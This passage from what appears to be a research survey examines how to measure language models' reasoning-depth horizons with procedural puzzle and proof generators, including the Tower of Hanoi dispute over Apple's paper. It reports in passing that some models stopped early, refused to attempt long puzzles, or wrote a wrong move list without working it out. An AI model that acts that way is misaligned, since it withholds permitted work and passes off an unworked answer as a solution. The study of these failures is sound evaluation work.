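Evaluators can test any of these comparisons before relying on it by training one copy of a small open model on the public generator, leaving another copy without that training, and checking whether the comparison distinguishes the two. ScaleLogic's depth-8 training took only 98 steps, so many research groups can afford this. A copy trained to imitate proofs would also be worth including, since a good diagnostic should flag it most clearly.

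If a model's horizon grows much faster on the public generator than on the sibling, the trend should use the sibling's figures for every model. If the two grow together, the public figures are usable, but they may still reflect how much logic practice developers have added to training. That practice can produce a real ability to chain steps, which the horizon will measure correctly, but the horizon can't show whether the models have improved as much at kinds of reasoning that nobody has written a generator for.

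## Generating problems with no fixed maximum depth

A private generator can also remove a test's depth ceiling. But a generator that only plants longer proofs will repeat the labelling faults of older datasets, and raising its difficulty setting may change much more than depth.

### Building a problem backwards from its goal

PROOFPLANT, a generator by Juran and colleagues, checks that solving each problem requires every planned step. The evaluator chooses the inference rules and requests a number of steps, an answer and some distractors.

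1. It starts from the goal and picks a rule that could produce it. The conditions of that rule become new goals, and the program repeats this until the proof is large enough. Any conditions that still have no support become the problem's premises.
2. It fills the proof with fresh names and adds the distractors. Some are irrelevant, and others are near misses that would reach the goal if they had one more premise.
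3. A solver works out the answer from the premises.
4. The program tests whether every planned step is mandatory. If so, it accepts the problem. Otherwise it blacklists the combination of rules that allowed the shortcut and tries again.
5. Templates turn the formulas into English.

Each problem comes with a certificate that lists its proof and mandatory steps. A program that shares no code with the generator can verify the certificate.

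One five-step problem is to prove that Kenji is calm from the following premises. Jonas studies law. Grace isn't busy. If Tara drinks tea, then Grace is busy. Kenji is calm or Nora is happy. If Jonas studies law, then if Tara doesn't drink tea, Nora isn't happy and Bob is tired.

| Step | Conclusion | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tara doesn't drink tea | Grace isn't busy |
| 2 | If Tara doesn't drink tea, Nora isn't happy and Bob is tired | Jonas studies law |
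| 3 | Nora isn't happy and Bob is tired | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Nora isn't happy | Step 3 |
| 5 | Kenji is calm | Step 4, since Kenji is calm or Nora is happy |

There is only one proof, and all five steps are mandatory. In the earlier chain from a to f, no step was mandatory because a solver could merge neighbouring implications. PROOFPLANT blacklists that pattern, in which one modus ponens step produces the fact used by the next. In this example, the fact about Tara comes from modus tollens instead (if a implies b and b is false, then a is false).

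The guarantee still depends on which rules the solver can use. If it could also turn "if Tara drinks tea, Grace is busy" into "if Grace isn't busy, Tara doesn't drink tea", it would never need modus tollens, and step 1 would become optional. The blacklist also prevents the generator from building plain chains like Harry's puzzle if the rules allow merging, so an evaluator who wants such chains has to leave merging out of the rule set.

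### Why not generate at random and filter?

Generating proofs at random and throwing away the problems with shortcuts would be simpler, but it would discard most of the long problems. About half of randomly generated problems with 8-step proofs need every planned step. At 30 steps, the share falls to 5% in propositional logic and 15% in monadic logic, which adds statements about everything of a given kind. Removing distractors doesn't eliminate a shortcut that lies inside the planned proof.

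Filtering is still practical at that size, taking about a quarter of a second per accepted problem. But if the share of propositional problems accepted kept falling at the same rate, only about one in 500 would be accepted at 60 steps. PROOFPLANT fulfilled 99–100% of requests for problems with 20, 30, 40 and 60 steps in both logics, and took at most about a third of a second per problem. Most of the benefit comes from building backwards and checking the result. Without the blacklist, the same method succeeded on 98–99% of 30-step requests when allowed 64 tries per request, though it took two to three and a half times as long.

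A proof's sixty mandatory steps can be split across several branches, so its longest chain may be shorter than sixty steps. In a sample of 400 propositional problems, proofs averaged 13.3 steps, all mandatory, but their longest branches averaged only 7.4. An evaluator can request a particular proof shape and should keep it consistent as problems get larger. Otherwise, one generator's 40-step problems might be long chains while another's might be many short branches that meet at the end.

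### Three models on the constructed problems

Juran and colleagues gave three models 600 monadic problems with 1 to 20 mandatory steps. The models had to classify a statement as proved by the premises, contradicted by them or left open. The table covers the 407 problems whose premises proved or contradicted the statement.

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 29 | 73 | 139 | 166 |
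| gpt-oss-120b, low effort, % correct | 89 | 40 | 13 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort, % correct | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |
| Gemma-4-31B, % correct | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort, % correct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The curve for gpt-oss-120b crosses 50% at around four steps, and more reasoning effort barely moves it. Its accuracy on the deepest problems is well below the one third that random guessing would give, because it answers "left open" when it can't find a proof. A fitted curve for these problems should therefore fall towards zero rather than a third. In every error the researchers traced by hand, the premise the model called missing was in the text.

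gpt-oss-120b seems to have failed both because of the depth and because longer problems made premises easier to overlook. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, its accuracy still fell from 58% on those with up to seven steps to 17% on those with 13 or more. But in a joint analysis of the high-effort runs, the number of premises predicted errors about as strongly as the number of mandatory steps.

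DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes, so the problems were solvable as written. Its horizon is right-censored, as is Gemma's, because the test was too shallow to find where either model's reasoning fails. A test with adjustable depth can still saturate if its maximum is set too low. This one stopped at 20 steps, although PROOFPLANT can build a 60-step problem in a fraction of a second.

The simplest precaution is to run a pilot before fixing the range, giving the strongest available model a few problems at 20 steps, then at 40, 80 and so on, until it fails most of them.

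### Counting operations and moves

PROOFPLANT is unusual in certifying its steps, but several other generators have tested models over a wider range of depths. *GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates school maths problems from a graph in which each node is a quantity and each link is part of a calculation. The program picks one quantity to ask for and counts the operations needed to calculate it. The number of quantities controls this count only roughly, so a filter selects problems with the exact count required. By contrast, only 26 of the 1,300 test problems in the original GSM8K take exactly eight operations.

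The table shows some results on the hardest of the three problem types, without distractors.

| Model | Operations at which accuracy first fell below 50% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 40 |
| o1-mini | 50 | 90 |
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | above 130 |

These models are all old now, but the same test measured a horizon of 6 for one model and 100 for another without censoring either, and measuring a trend requires that range. For three models on the medium problems, a smooth S-shaped curve explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy.

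The operation count includes operations on separate branches, so it is closer to the size of a proof than to its depth. Problems also get longer as operations are added. GSM-Infinite can change length separately by adding quantities that depend on the original ones but never affect the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score, based on the area under its accuracy curves, fell by 58% when the added text brought problems to 8,000 tokens, and by 71% at 32,000. Even at the same length and number of operations, 17 of 18 models did worse on medium problems that required working back from a total to its parts than on those that required working forward from parts to a total. A test of depth therefore needs the same mix of the two directions at every depth.

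Newer results on GSM-Infinite need the generator checks from the previous section. For example, *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) used the GSM-Infinite generator to produce both training problems and 1,600 test problems.

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) generates puzzles in which the solver finds a way through a maze and collects keys for locked doors. The program places the keys and doors by working backwards from the destination. It can't set the length of the route directly, so it generates many mazes and labels each with the number of actions on its best route. The mazes have no loops, so only one path connects any two rooms. Separate settings control how often the solver must double back for a key and how many irrelevant facts the prompt contains.

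Ramezanali and colleagues fitted the geometric curve in the form

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = e^{-L/L_0}$$

where *L* is the number of actions. *L*₀ ranged from 1.6 for Llama 3.2-3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Multiplying by 0.69 converts these to 50% horizons of about 1 and 59 actions. The fit is only approximate. For Gemini on routes of 40 to 60 actions, it predicts between 50% and 63%, whereas the experiment on irrelevant facts found over 70% when there were none. Accuracy dropped to about 20% when the prompt contained as many irrelevant facts as relevant ones, so a depth horizon from seqBench means little unless the amount of noise is reported with it. A late addition to the paper says that GPT-5 shows the same kind of decline.

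### When a harder setting also means more reading or more search

A problem can be large without being deep, as Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. In NLGraph, an older test, a model must decide whether a path connects two points in a network. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 96% and 99% on its hard problems, which have at least 26 points. But a solver needs to look fewer than two links ahead, on average, to choose the right first move.

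Rameshkumar and colleagues built a test, DeepRD, around this "lookahead", the number of rounds of search needed to settle the first move. Lookahead ranges from 2 to 800, and the number of links leaving the starting point is set separately to 2, 4, 8 or 16. In one form of the test, the model must write out a whole path through a list of links. In the other, the links are written as English rules, such as "if someone is a cat, they are a mammal", and the model only has to choose the next step in the proof.

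Accuracy on whole paths dropped sharply at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and on the English version at around 16 to 32. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 found 10% of the paths when there were two starting links and none when there were more. On the English version, accuracy levelled off near 50% with two links and 25% with four, as random guessing would predict. Each combination of settings has only ten problems, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 26 points. The test can therefore show roughly where performance collapses, but not the exact lookahead.

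DeepRD also includes simple chains of 2 to 1,536 links, which require no search. Models did better on these but still failed at large depths. When the links were listed in path order, every model was nearly perfect. The depth and the amount of text were the same, so much of the difficulty must have come from finding the next link in a jumbled list. In 15 of 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that there was no path, it had overlooked a link it needed. This resembles gpt-oss-120b's missing premises. Shuffling had little effect in seqBench, perhaps because its lists were shorter.

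Researchers can easily mistake the effect of longer prompts for an effect of harder reasoning. *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activity responded to small disturbances as graph problems got harder. Much of the apparent change in response came from the prompts getting longer.

Changing a problem's size can change both how much search it requires and how long its solution is. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offers 44 tasks with adjustable sizes. Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, ranges from 3 disks to 12, which raises the shortest solution from 7 moves to 4,095. N-Queens, which asks for an arrangement of chess queens that don't attack each other, uses boards from 4×4 to 12×12. Larger boards mainly add possibilities to search, so a horizon of "8" would mean something different in each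 task.

BeyondBench uses solvers to confirm that a puzzle has one solution or to list all of them, and it counts any valid solution as correct. Its claim to resist contamination covers only exact copies of problems, and Srivastava and colleagues consider it legitimate for a model to learn a general method from similar ones. The best result highlighted for its hardest group of tasks is 56%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

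BeyondBench shrinks a puzzle until the expected solution fits the model's token limit, which is its main problem for measuring a trend across model generations. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model limited to 32,000 tokens gets at most 8 disks, which take 255 moves, while one limited to 128,000 could get 10 disks, which take 1,023. This is a reasonable way to avoid impossible tasks, but the two models' average scores then come from different tests.

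### Levels, tiers and chained problems

Some newer tests make problems harder in several ways at once. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. A generator produces a set of arguments, and an argument engine computes which conclusions still hold. Replacing this engine with an independently written one changed no overall score by more than 0.1 points.

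ArgGYM has 15 levels. Higher levels can have longer derivations, more branches, more competing arguments and more distractors. Its results are recent and still leave room for improvement at the highest levels.

| Model | Levels 1–5, % solved | Levels 11–15, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 45.2 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high effort | 76.7 | 49.6 |
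| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 88.1 | 76.5 |

Deveci and colleagues warn that the levels are not a calibrated scale of difficulty. After they accounted for the structure of each problem, the level had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks. To measure a depth horizon, an analyst would need to use the length of each derivation instead of the level numbers. The benchmark combines a fixed set of 1,440 problems, which makes results easy to compare, with a generator for fresh ones. Training on problems from the generator raised a small Qwen model's score from 20.4% to 53.3% on unseen problems, and by 32 points on levels above those it had trained on.

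ProofGrid has no single difficulty setting, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou would have to design another task to make it harder. Its 15 tasks include basic ones and some that no model yet solves. Its strength is its checker, a program that checks the whole proof and finds the first serious mistake but ignores minor slips in notation. The problems and proofs fit on a few pages, so failures are unlikely to come from the length of the text. On the basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%, though their scores on the saturated MATH-500 were less than four points apart.

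Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish ceiling saturation, when the best two or three models score around 95%, from discriminative saturation, when most models score above 90%. They think only discriminative saturation makes a test obsolete. That is fair for a test meant to rank models of every level, but ceiling saturation is already a serious problem for measuring a trend across generations, because the trend depends heavily on the newest and strongest models.

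Evaluators can also increase depth by chaining existing problems. *R-Horizon* (2025) replaces a number in one maths problem with an expression based on the answer to the previous problem. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem contains the number 30, the new version replaces 30 with "the first answer plus 18". The model must get every answer right. Chains have up to 16 problems from MATH-500 or up to five from AIME, a harder maths competition.

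If chaining added no difficulty, accuracy on five problems would be about the single-problem accuracy to the fifth power.

| Model and test | One problem, % | Five problems, expected % | Five problems, actual % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3 | 51 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3 | 67 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7 | 72 | 69.2 |

Qwen fell far short of the expected figure on the 2025 problems but almost reached it on the 2024 ones, so chaining does not inevitably cause the extra loss. Some models also stopped after answering only some of the problems, which reflects how they handle a long assignment as much as how deeply they can reason.

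Training can remove much of the loss in accuracy from chaining problems together. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.8% of eight-problem chains from MATH-500, compared with the 59% expected from its accuracy on single problems. After reinforcement learning on chains of four, it solved 50.6% of the eight-problem chains, while its accuracy on single problems rose by only one percentage point.

Each link is a whole competition problem with an unknown number of steps, so a chain of five links doesn't have a depth of five. The construction also leaves every answer unchanged, because the inserted expression equals the original number, so a model that remembers a published problem can answer it without solving the previous one.

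### What each setting changes

The table compares the tests in this section, so it leaves out ScaleLogic.

| Test | What a harder setting changes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| PROOFPLANT | Mandatory steps; usually also premises | 1–20 steps tested on models, 60 generated |
| GSM-Infinite | Operations and length; padding is separate | 2 to over 130 operations |
| seqBench | Actions and relevant facts; backtracking and noise are separate | Grids from 5×5 to about 50×50 |
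| DeepRD, chains | Depth and length, with no search | 2–1,536 links |
| DeepRD, branching | Search and length; number of starting links is separate | Lookahead of 2–800 |
| BeyondBench | Size, which affects search, solution length or both | Varies by task |
| ArgGYM | Depth, branching, conflicts and distractors together | 15 levels |
| ProofGrid | The kind of task | 15 tasks |
| *R-Horizon* | Number of linked problems and length | Up to 16 problems |

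None of these tests changes depth alone, mainly because deeper problems tend to be longer. Padding the shallow problems to the same length fixes that but gives them a larger share of distractors, which can also lower accuracy. Tower of Hanoi avoids the problem because its rules stay the same as the solution grows, but a model can follow a well-known procedure, and the answer becomes very long.

### A generator for fitting a trend

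A generator meant for this purpose should meet the following requirements.

- The evaluator sets the number of mandatory steps directly, under published inference rules. The program also records the longest branch, and the shape of the proofs stays similar at every depth.
- Depths double from one level to the next, for example 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The range continues until the strongest model fails most problems at two levels, and the evaluator keeps the old levels when adding new ones.
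- Branching, distractors and wording have their own settings, which stay fixed. Every model takes one series with a constant ratio of distractors and another with all prompts padded to the same length. If the two give different trends, length is part of the explanation.
- The order of the premises is random at every depth.
- Each level has the same mix of answers, and negation is equally common in all of them. In one set of randomly generated proofs, Juran and colleagues found that a negated statement was a stronger clue to the answer in deep problems than in shallow ones.
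- Unprovable problems come from real proofs with one premise removed, so they look like the others. They get their own accuracy curve.
- The model writes out its steps in a form that a program can check, which gives the position of the first mistake as well as the final answer.
- A solver computes every answer, and independently written code checks a sample.
- All models face the same depths, whatever their token limits.
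- Each test uses new random seeds, and the evaluator stores the seeds, the code version and every response. Later analysts can then recreate the exact problems and run them on any old model that is still available.

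## Running very deep tests within token, cost and solvability limits

Even when a generator has no maximum depth, practical limits restrict how deep a test can go. A model can write only so many tokens in one response, and its context window limits the combined length of the prompt and response. Deep problems also cost more to run, and some generators produce large instances that have no solution. Any of these can reduce accuracy to zero beyond some depth, which looks the same on a plot as a failure of reasoning. In June 2025, a paper from Apple set off a public dispute over whether its results showed a failure of reasoning or the effect of such limits.

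### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) uses four puzzles whose size depends on a single number, *N*. The Tower of Hanoi has *N* disks, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers on a line must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. In Blocks World, the solver must rebuild two stacks of blocks as one.

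| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Where models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^*N* − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (*N* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Depends on *N* and the boat | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to *N* | By 30 blocks, for DeepSeek-R1 |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They could write up to 64,000 tokens in most cases and attempted each size 25 times. A simulator replayed their moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

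Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle. Near that point, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on how far such models' reasoning can scale.

### Answers too long to write and puzzles with no solution

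The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. It estimates that a Tower of Hanoi answer takes about 10 tokens per move. The last column of the table below shows the chance that a model gives a flawless answer if it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the answer | Chance of no mistake |
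|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out a Tower of Hanoi solution for more than 12 disks, so failures on larger puzzles don't show a limit in reasoning. However, the models were already failing at 8 disks. Lawsen first put the limit at 6 or 7 disks by assuming that a model rewrites the full list of moves at every step. After readers objected that models don't do this, he corrected the figure and argued instead that models stop early rather than run out of tokens. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

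Lawrence Chan found better evidence for this when he repeated the experiment for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working the moves out. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try.

The River Crossing results had a more basic fault, in that models got zero on puzzles that had no solution. The paper used a boat for three people with four or more pairs, but a boat that size can get at most five pairs across. A boat for two can get at most three pairs across, and a boat for four can get any number across.

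### The reply from Apple

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and those with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, which is too early for truncation to explain.

Early mistakes have more than one possible cause, though. A model that stops working and guesses the list, as Chan observed, would go wrong early and use fewer thinking tokens. A model that worked through every move but got 1% of them wrong would also go wrong early, at around move 100 on average, however many disks there were. The collapse also looks more sudden than it is, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. In the table above, adding four disks takes accuracy from 77% to under 2%, even though the error rate per move is constant and very small.

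The experiment with supplied algorithms is weaker than it looks. Models already know the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it gives them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues responded by pointing to Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the procedure they supplied for it tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still has to do the search.

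### Later reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each configuration. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Each answer was short, yet the model still began to fail at about eight disks. This is good evidence that answer length wasn't the only problem. Small independent mistakes could still explain the failures, because all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle had to be right. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without solving the puzzle.

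Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that the models Apple tested had mostly failed. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which needs nearly 200 crossings but only requires sending two pairs over and bringing one pair back each time. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, which leave much less room for error. The number of pairs and the number of moves are therefore both poor measures of difficulty.

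The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves without using code, even when the token limit was high enough. The broader claim that this failure shows a fundamental limit is not supported.

### The same puzzles in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. Accuracy still dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that varied by puzzle, so newer models still have a limit. Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. The Tower of Hanoi results can't support that inference, since a constant error rate per move also produces a sudden drop, as their own formula implies.

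*LEAD* reports much deeper successes on Checker Jumping, but with a lot of help. The prompt contains a rule for choosing a good move directly, and a separate call to the model makes each move from the current position. When repeated attempts at a move disagree, the model looks eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and the method takes a vote. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, whereas the models Apple tested had collapsed at 24 moves.

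These 323 moves don't amount to a depth horizon of 323, because each call starts from the correct notation of a position and has to get only a few moves right. The results also don't decline steadily with puzzle size. With simple voting on each move and no looking ahead, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15. Most mistakes came from writing down the new position, typically by adding or dropping one letter in a long row of identical ones. *LEAD* suggests numbering the checkers, which might remove much of this difficulty without changing the moves.

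Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) discusses Apple's paper alongside the gold-medal results that reasoning models achieved soon afterwards at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also describes later research in which models did well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. The medals at least show that a model can solve very hard problems without being able to copy out a thousand disk moves, but neither result measures how many steps a model can chain.

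### Tasks that become tedious

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline on tasks with no puzzle to work out. Their generators produce word-counting exercises, logical formulas, travel plans and maths problems built from proof trees, and each has settings that add more of the same kind of work. The researchers also note that Lawsen's comment began as a joke, but they consider some of its criticisms of Apple's paper legitimate.

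The table shows the percentage of word-counting problems solved. The model had to count every word on a list.

| Words on the list | Minimum paragraph size | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 90 | 55 |
| 3 | 150 | 95 | 55 | 5 |
| 6 | 50 | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| 6 | 150 | 95 | 35 | 0 |

OpenAI's o1 fell below 40% with three or more words once the minimum paragraph size reached 2,000. A test that stopped at 150, where o1 seems unaffected, would not have shown this drop.

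Each setting has only 20 problems, so one problem is worth five percentage points, and a score of 95% is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 99%. A problem also counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so a model that was right on only 45% of attempts would score about 95% if its attempts were independent. These figures can show a large decline, but they can't be used to estimate a horizon based on single attempts.

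Malek and colleagues attribute the failures to accumulated small errors, overlooked details in long texts, and guessing in place of calculation. They acknowledge that text length usually grows with the amount of work, so the curves can't distinguish accumulated errors from overlooked details. Newer models go further before they fail, but GPT-5.5's decline beyond depth 16 on ProLong shows that long tasks are still a problem.

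The study also includes 97 famous puzzles edited to make them trivial. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the chameleons can never all become the same colour. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so they can pair off with the yellow ones and all turn maroon, yet models often reused the reasoning for the original. All of the models did better when the easy version was about football fans. A puzzle's fame can also help models. Chan found that they did much better on River Crossing when he called the characters missionaries and cannibals. A depth test should therefore avoid well-known puzzles or at least disguise them.

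### Separating depth from length and search

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of required depth because a solution can have many moves without needing a long chain of reasoning. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives models a rule for finding any move from its number. The position of the last 1 in the number's binary form shows which disk to move, and that disk's fixed cycle gives the peg. A solver who knows this rule can work out move 700 without the first 699, so a 1,023-move answer may be 1,023 short calculations rather than a chain of 1,023 steps.

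The same paper suggests controlling for answer length by asking for only the first 30 moves of a ten-disk puzzle, so the answer stays the same length if the evaluator adds disks. A simpler control is to give the model a finished solution and ask it to copy the list with the pegs renamed. If it makes mistakes when copying 500 moves, its failure to produce 500 moves is weak evidence about its reasoning. For deduction problems, asking for a one-word answer avoids most of the difficulty with length, although the model's working still uses tokens.

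Padding every prompt to the same size controls for text length. To control for search, an evaluator can supply a rule that always identifies a correct next step, as *LEAD* does, and compare accuracy with and without it. The difference shows how much of the difficulty comes from finding the correct steps. A deduction test can also control for search by allowing only one rule for each conclusion.

### Refusals, code and truncated answers

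Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. This shows that the models know the method, but it can't measure depth, because the same short program solves 3 disks or 30. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, describe the reported cliff as an "agentic gap", and Chan likewise argues for judging a model together with its tools. That is sensible for predicting what a product can do. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study the model's own reasoning, which is also what a depth trend is meant to measure.

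Letting models use tools would change the results considerably. Srivastava and colleagues report that on BeyondBench, the set of adjustable puzzles from the previous section, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 17% lower without tools and GPT-5-nano's was 44% lower.

Refusals should have their own column in the results. Stating in the prompt that the full answer is required and that there is enough room for it can make them rarer. Counting any remaining refusals as wrong measures what the model will do, while excluding them probably overstates what it can do, because models are more likely to refuse problems that are hard for them. It is best to report the horizon both ways.

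Truncated answers need similar care:

- If the answer contains a wrong step before the cut, it counts as a failure, just as it would have with more room.
- If every step up to the cut is right, the run is right-censored at that step. An answer cut off after 3,000 correct moves shows that the model can make 3,000 correct moves.
- If the model was still thinking and had written no answer, there is nothing to score. The evaluator can calculate accuracy first with all such runs counted as wrong and then with all counted as right, and rerun them with a higher limit if the horizon changes much.

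Dropping truncated runs would make the model look better than it is, because the runs that go badly are often the longest. Srivastava and colleagues flag any response that uses more than 85% of the token limit. Most providers also report why a response ended, which identifies truncated responses more directly.

### Checking the instances and the checker

An evaluator can avoid the River Crossing mistake by skipping any problem for which a solver finds no solution, as BeyondBench does. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) more simply used only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size. An evaluator who deliberately includes impossible problems has to accept "no solution" as a correct answer.

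The program that marks the answers needs testing as well. Utsho and colleagues' published procedure for Checker Jumping treats a jump as valid if the middle cell is occupied. The rules also require the checker in that cell to be the other colour, so the procedure would accept some illegal jumps. Running the marking program on a few deliberately illegal solutions would reveal this kind of mistake.

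### Working out a budget

Suppose a model writes about 1,000 tokens to read and set up a deduction problem and another 300 for each step. The table gives the cost of 100 problems at each depth, at an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens.

| Depth | Tokens per response | Tokens for 100 problems | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,200 | 220,000 | $2.20 |
| 8 | 3,400 | 340,000 | $3.40 |
| 16 | 5,800 | 580,000 | $5.80 |
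| 32 | 10,600 | 1,060,000 | $10.60 |
| 64 | 20,200 | 2,020,000 | $20.20 |
| 128 | 39,400 | 3,940,000 | $39.40 |
| All | | 8,160,000 | $81.60 |

Testing ten models would cost $816. The deepest level accounts for nearly half of that, but running fewer problems there would leave the widest margins of error where strong models' horizons are likely to be. Prompts can cost as much as responses. Padding all 600 prompts to 62,000 tokens, the typical length of ProLong's deepest problems, would add 37 million input tokens per model, or about $74 at $2 per million.

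The deepest level that fits within an output limit is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{L - c}{t}$$

where *L* is the limit, *c* is the fixed overhead and *t* is the number of tokens per step. With a limit of 64,000 and the figures above, the model could reach depth 210. But *t* varies widely. When GPT-5.2 made each Checker Jumping move in a separate call, *LEAD*'s totals work out at about 1,600 tokens per move. At that rate, the same limit would stop a model after 39 steps, and a plot would show a collapse between depths 32 and 64 whatever its reasoning ability. These are averages, so the limit needs to be well above them to leave room for the longer responses.

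Methods that check each move cost far more. *LEAD* estimates 43.5 million tokens for one solution with 17 checkers of each colour, which would cost $435 at the price above. Even without such checks, the move lists alone for 25 attempts at a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take 8.2 million tokens, about as many as the entire deduction test.

A pilot can save much of this money. Testing ten problems at each of the six depths would cost about $8 and show roughly where accuracy crosses 50%, how many tokens each step takes and whether any responses reach the token limit. If accuracy crosses 50% between depths 32 and 64, another 100 problems at each of those two depths would bring the total to $39, less than half the cost of the full table. The two most important depths would also get slightly more problems than in the full table.

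## Joining results from different test suites on one scale

A trend covering several years nearly always includes models tested on different suites. Developers have withdrawn many older models, leaving only their old scores, which mostly come from suites that are too easy for current models. To plot both groups on one chart, an analyst has to estimate how the old models would have scored on the new suite, or the new models on the old one.

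### Why no single suite covers every generation

A test can't separate two models if its problems are too hard or too easy for both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an example of each. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an early test of whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to.

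Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 well-known benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores existed. The oldest and newest models have almost no tests in common, because the later benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out and few people ran the early benchmarks on late models.

A procedural generator does better because it can produce problems of depth 1 for the weakest models and depth 64 for the strongest. But nobody can be sure in advance how deep the problems will need to be. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* makes the same point about benchmarks in general, noting that the tests that would challenge the AIs of 2035 don't exist yet. Very old models are also hard to test. GPT-2 often wouldn't answer in the required form, and its score would then be a poor measure of how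 many steps it can chain.

### When the names stay and the difficulty jumps

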